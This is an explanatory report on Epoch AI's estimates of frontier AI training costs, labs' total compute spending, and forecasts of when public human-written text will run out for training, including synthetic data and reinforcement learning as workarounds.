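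The levels do depend on it. Cloud prices give costs about twice as high on average, since rent also has to cover the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit. The AI Index published the cloud-price figures, which AltIndex's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by more than 4,300% Since 2020* puts next to the amortized ones:

| Final training run | Amortized hardware and energy | Cloud rental |
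|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about $40 million | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | $191 million |

GPT-4 cost more to train than Gemini Ultra by the amortized method, but less by the rental method. Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs, AI chips that it designs and rents out but doesn't sell. The rental figure includes the margin Google charges its customers, while the amortized figure uses an estimate of what a TPU costs Google.

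That estimate is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 chip cost $2,203 to manufacture and that an equivalent chip would sell for $12,119 on the open market. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. They consider their amortized costs accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs (the kind of chip Nvidia sells) and a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. Excluding the TPU models raises the growth rate to about 3× a year.

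Cottier and colleagues could check their cost estimates against only two models with known costs. The final training run of BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, cost about $1.2 million. The amortized method gave $0.8–0.9 million and the cloud method $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's training logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the amortized method gave $0.7 million and the cloud method $1.5 million. The amortized estimate was too low both times, so the amortized estimate of $40 million for GPT-4 is probably low as well.

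### Staff and experiments

Over a model's whole development, R&D staff account for 29–49% of the cost, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. The amortized hardware cost rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, but the staff share stayed about the same, because the number of contributors rose too, from 25 to 284.

The staff figures are partly guesswork. Cottier and colleagues counted the people credited in each model's paper and put their median pay at $330,000 a year, including equity. For every model but Gemini Ultra, they assumed that each person spent between 5% and 80% of their time on it, with a median of 20%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, partly because Google credited 941 people and partly because its chips were cheap. Without equity, the staff share drops to 19–33% across the models.

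To account for experiments, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. They based this on a few cases. For example, OPT-175B's developers said the total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. The estimates leave out the cost of acquiring training data and of the data center building.

### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They extrapolated from GPT-4, which came out 3.8 years before then, in March 2023, and cost $40 million. Growth of 2.4× a year over that time multiplies the cost by 2.4^3.8, or 28, which gives $1.1 billion. The ends of the growth rate's confidence interval give $560 million and $2.3 billion. If the cost instead starts at the cloud price of $78 million and grows by 2.5× a year, it passes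 $1 billion around the end of 2025.

Some people in the industry expected billion-dollar training runs sooner. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year.

Cottier and colleagues worried that only a handful of large companies and governments would be able to pay for such runs, leaving academics and the wider public with less influence on how the technology develops and less oversight of it. They also saw a possible benefit, since fewer developers might find it easier to coordinate on responsible development. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary for Epoch's website, they add that growth could stall if investors doubt that the returns will justify the cost.

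### Single training runs since 2024

Grok 4's training run is one of the best-documented large runs since then. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. A rental-price method and a depreciation method both gave this cost. The forecast's growth line, drawn from GPT-4, had reached only about $300 million by then, well below the estimate for Grok 4. The estimate of chip-hours relies on vague statements by xAI.

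The training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, was probably in the same range. Epoch AI estimates that the model used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges gives about $390 million.

The known record then stopped rising. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch's database, using the paper's measure of amortized hardware plus energy. In July 2026 the record was about $400 million in 2023 dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, while the growth line had reached about $740 million. Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, so there may be more expensive runs whose cost nobody outside the companies has estimated. But part of the pause was real. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's total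 research budget was growing.

Many successful models cost far less to train than the record. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-4 had cost roughly the same.

The most likely candidate for a billion-dollar training run is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of its cost. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rate for the older H100, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a billion dollars would pay for about seven months. Astra's newer chips presumably cost more per hour, so a shorter run could have cost that much. The forecast may well turn out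 right, but the largest run with a published cost estimate comes to about half a billion dollars.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5× a year. This fits its other figures. Training compute for frontier language models has grown by 5× a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has recently improved by 1.49× a year, so spending would have to grow by about 3.4× a year. But the rate doesn't describe the most expensive runs since GPT-4. At 3.5× a year, a cost of $40 million would have grown to $2.6 billion by July 2026, more than six times the highest estimate in Epoch's database.

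### What labs spend on compute in total

A lab's total compute bill is much larger than the cost of any one training run, because it also covers experiments and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and about $2 billion on inference. OpenAI has committed to spending a total of about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly three times its 2025 budget.

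Anthropic's bill has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The two companies' totals aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic pays for the compute when a cloud partner sells access to its models, but OpenAI did not before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

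Final training runs take up a small part of this money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs for each company's released models and divided it by the company's R&D compute spending. The last column of the table gives total R&D compute spending as a multiple of the cost of the final runs.

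| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

So between 77% and 90% of R&D compute spending went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. All three multiples are above 4, the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a single model. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a company's research budget also pays for work on later models. It also compares spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in computing operations is probably smaller. Even so, a median of 2.2 now looks too low for a company's research as a whole.

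If experiments cost more than Cottier and colleagues assumed, staff should make up a smaller share of the total. Figures that Epoch AI took from the two Chinese companies' filings for 2025 slightly support this. Staff made up 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, just below the 2024 study's range of 29–49%. The staff figures include people who don't do research, so the share for R&D staff alone is even lower.

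The size of the research budget also affects concerns about concentration. A company that could pay for one $500 million run would still fall far short of OpenAI's research in 2024. But MiniMax and Z.ai each developed models for a few percent of OpenAI's budget. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders, though only MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that explanation, and three companies are too few to tell whether they are right.

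### The data hub and Data Insights

Epoch AI opened its public data hub in 2024, apparently around the middle of the year. The hub started with just over 800 notable models, compared with the 796 counted in the cost study. A second dataset held more than 180 models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Visitors could plot the data, read how Epoch had collected it, and see "key insights".

Data Insights seem to have grown out of that selection. Each is a short investigation that presents one finding with one graph, usually with an explanation of the method and its assumptions. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* reports 14 for that year but doesn't date the first. Epoch didn't start publishing them on a weekly schedule until 2025, well after the four studies.

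An early example, Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, reuses the cost study's growth rate of 2.4× a year. The text on Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* adds that about half of the money goes on GPUs. The title slightly overstates the growth rate, since 2.4× a year means doubling every nine and a half months. Doubling every eight months would be 2.8× a year.

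Epoch AI published 38 new Data Insights in 2025, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026). One of the most popular broke down OpenAI's compute spending.

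## When public human text will be used up

Larger training runs need more text, and training sets grow much faster than the supply of human-written text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made Epoch's first forecast of when developers would run out of text. They estimated that 9 trillion words of high-quality text existed, or about 11 trillion tokens (range 4.6 to 17 trillion words), and that training sets would reach that size during 2024. They expected low-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, to last until 2032 or 2040, depending on how they projected demand.

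Text counted as high-quality if it had passed some kind of filter, such as peer review, editing on Wikipedia or upvotes on Reddit. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of words in digitized books, scientific papers and public code. They assumed that these sources make up 30–50% of all high-quality text, the same share as in existing training sets, and scaled up their estimate to get the total.

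Demand for text grew about as fast as expected, but the estimate of the stock was too low. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire estimated stock.

In June 2024, a revised *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the date to 2028, citing two findings from 2023. Penedo and colleagues had found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can outperform those trained on curated collections. Web text is far more abundant, so counting it raised the estimated stock fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that a model can train on the same text several times and learn nearly as much from each pass, which raised the effective stock by another factor of 2 to 5.

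### How much text there is

The revised estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index. To infer this number, Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, some common and some rare, measured the share of pages in a large web sample that contain each word, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word is on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index has about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

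A page has about 7,000 bytes of text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Including the uncertainty in each factor raises the central estimate to about 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Google's counts are one source of doubt. The numbers it supplies to software developers, which the researchers used, are about twice as high as those on its ordinary search page.

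They then assumed that 10–40% of this text is good enough for training, which leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens, and that training on it repeatedly can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. The resulting effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch's website gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

New writing adds little to the supply of public text. Google's index has not grown steadily over the past decade, possibly because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Estimates of the share of links that break each year range from 2% to 16%.

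### How fast developers use it

The demand forecast gives equal weight to two projections. One starts from about 10 trillion tokens and assumes that training sets keep growing 2.4× a year, as they have in the past. At that rate, the 40-fold increase to 400 trillion tokens takes ln 40 / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years, or until early 2028 if counted from the start of 2024.

The other projection ties text to compute, assuming that developers follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. N is then D/20, so C = 6ND becomes 0.3D², and

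D = √(C/0.3)

This gives 4.1 × 10^14 tokens, or about 400 trillion, for 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the compute Epoch expected the largest training run to reach in 2028. The two projections agree because the best number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows by 5× a year, tokens grow by 2.2×.

The combined forecast is that training sets will match the full stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a median of 2028. Because demand grows so fast, a tenfold error in the estimated stock would move the date by only 2.6 years, and the difference between 300 and 400 trillion tokens would move it by four months.

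Overtraining makes a model cheaper to run but uses up public text sooner. Villalobos and colleagues modeled a company that divides its compute between training a model and serving it to customers, who use it more if it is better or cheaper. If customers care little about price, the most profitable model roughly follows the 20-to-1 rule. If they care more, it is trained on about five times as many tokens per parameter, and in the most extreme case the researchers considered, 100 times as many.

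Overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the tokens needed for a given amount of compute by √k. Fivefold overtraining therefore takes 2.2 times as much text, about a year's growth, and moves the date to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much and moves it to 2025. Meta had already overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of 11.

### Ways around a shortage

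O'Brien (2024) reported the forecast for the Associated Press, and Fortune ran the story under the headline *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*. The researchers themselves thought that developers would need new techniques to keep improving models after 2030, but wrote that "we expect such efforts to succeed". AI companies were spending far more on compute than on data, so they could afford to pay much more for data if it became scarce.

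Developers could also add parameters while keeping the training set fixed, which is called undertraining. In the Chinchilla formula, this shrinks the parameter term toward zero and leaves the data term unchanged. With 300 trillion tokens and Epoch's refitted values, the two terms are nearly equal in a compute-optimal model, at about 0.011 each. Even unlimited parameters would therefore only halve the loss that scaling can still remove. With unlimited text, a developer could get the same improvement by using about 56 times more compute. Villalobos and colleagues round this up to two orders of magnitude, and estimate that undertraining could sustain progress for three to six years, at a declining rate.

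Synthetic data, or text generated by models, has no obvious upper limit. But as of 2024, it had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as math and coding, where software can often check whether an answer is right. There was also evidence that models trained on generated text miss some of what they would have learned from human text.

Images and video are plentiful, but language models may learn little from them. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as 30 tokens, and put the world's stock of video at about one quadrillion (10^15) tokens. But they assume a trillion seconds of YouTube uploads a year for ten years, with YouTube making up 7% of the internet, which gives about four quadrillion. If most of the useful information is in the speech, which has at most 5 tokens a second, the total is 0.7 quadrillion. Adding video to the web's text would delay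 the date when text runs out by one year on the lower figure and two and a half years on the higher one. Genomics and astronomy produce far more data than either images or video, but it is noisy and repetitive, and nobody knows whether it would help with language.

Private text is another large reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are 760 trillion tokens on closed platforms such as Facebook and over a quadrillion in instant messages, and that using all of it would delay the exhaustion of text by less than two years. They doubted that developers would use much of it, because of legal obstacles and because it is split among competing companies. Meta has since used some of the text from its own platforms. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the training data for its Llama 4 models included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's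 interactions with its AI assistant.

The last option is to learn more from each token. In its study of algorithmic progress, Epoch estimated that data efficiency improves by about 2.5× a year, though this figure is very uncertain. At that rate, better methods could replace the entire yearly growth in training sets. But the estimate includes gains from choosing better text, which gets harder as good text runs out.

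### The forecast in its first year

The first year of the forecast window is nearly over, and no developer is known to have used up the stock. The table compares some of the largest known training sets with the sizes implied by growth of 2.4× a year from 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024. The figures for Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 come from Epoch AI, and the one for Llama 4 Scout comes from Stanford CRFM. The others come from two documents by Chinese developers, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*.

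| Model | Date | Training tokens | Growth line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 31 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 trillion, including images and video | 31 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | about 90 trillion (mid-2026) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | more than 35 trillion | about 90 trillion (mid-2026) |

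Training sets kept up with the forecast for the first year. Qwen3's was 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's, matching the historical growth rate. Since then the largest known training set has hardly grown, whereas growth at the historical rate would have brought it to about 130 trillion tokens by now. If that rate resumed today from 40 trillion, training sets would reach 400 trillion in the second half of 2029, later than Epoch's median date but well inside its interval. Epoch doesn't appear to have changed its forecast date since June 2024.

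Forty trillion tokens is a tenth of the effective stock, but that stock counts repeated use. Without repetition, there are only 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens. If Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were all human text with no repeats, they would make up between 18% and 70% of that smaller stock.

The pause needn't mean that developers ran short of text. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, attributes the slower growth of pre-training to a shortage of chips and to developers finding cheaper ways to improve models. It cites an Epoch researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. The 2028 projection assumes a run 50 times larger.

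The open models in the table also used fairly little compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion for each token, so its pre-training took about 10^25 FLOP (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion), half Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. It was trained on 670 tokens per active parameter, 34 times the Chinchilla ratio, though that ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Overtraining has therefore gone further than the fivefold case, but on much smaller runs than the forecast assumed for frontier models.

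It's hard to say how much text the leading closed models were trained on. Epoch AI's table of training sets, which runs to August 2025, has no figure for any Claude or Gemini model. OpenAI's only entries after GPT-4 are two open models released on the same day, one listed at 23 trillion tokens and the other, with no explanation, at 150 trillion. A compute-optimal run of 10^27 FLOP would use 58 trillion tokens, and fivefold overtraining would raise that to about 130 trillion. So a closed model could be on the growth line without anyone outside the company knowing.

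A token count alone wouldn't show how much new human text a model was trained on, because it can also include repeated text, synthetic text and images. Even Meta, which publishes its token counts, got a score of zero from Stanford CRFM on disclosure of its main public datasets.

### Model-generated text and reinforcement learning

Synthetic text now makes up a large part of some training sets. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of 20 trillion tokens for which a data company, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion. About 6.5 trillion of those are web text made with methods that build on rephrasing existing pages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, was trained on up to 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. Nearly 17% of the whole set is worked solutions with the reasoning written out.

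That leaves about 12 trillion tokens of other text in each mix, less than Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024 and far below the 50 to 200 trillion that Epoch considers usable. Perhaps these developers generate text because it improves a model more per token than another 10 trillion tokens of web pages would. Or much less of the web may be worth training on than Epoch assumed, in which case good text is already scarce.

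The *K2-Horizon* developers found that generated text easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns at the scale of trillions of tokens, and they name diversity as the main constraint on their data. They filtered out defects such as cut-off passages and endless loops, but didn't check whether the text was correct. By contrast, the synthetic math and code that worked in 2024 could be checked. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that synthetic text often teaches models less than human text does, and that training sets with no human text often do worse than mixtures. Rephrasing web pages also still requires human originals.

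Forethought thinks that limits on the amount and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. In its view, the shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for it. This is a judgment in an essay rather than a measurement, but it fits the finding by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report*, that improvements increasingly come from post-training. They still list data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

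In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts, so the model produces its own training material. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 this way for areas such as math, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The method needs tasks that can be graded reliably, and people still have to create many of them. Companies build tasks out of existing software and pay professionals for demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose.

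Forethought points out that what models learn from such tasks still carries over to other kinds of work only to a limited extent, so developers may need to build tasks for most of the skills they want. Making better training material should also get harder once models outperform the best human experts, because developers will have no better human examples to use. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it.
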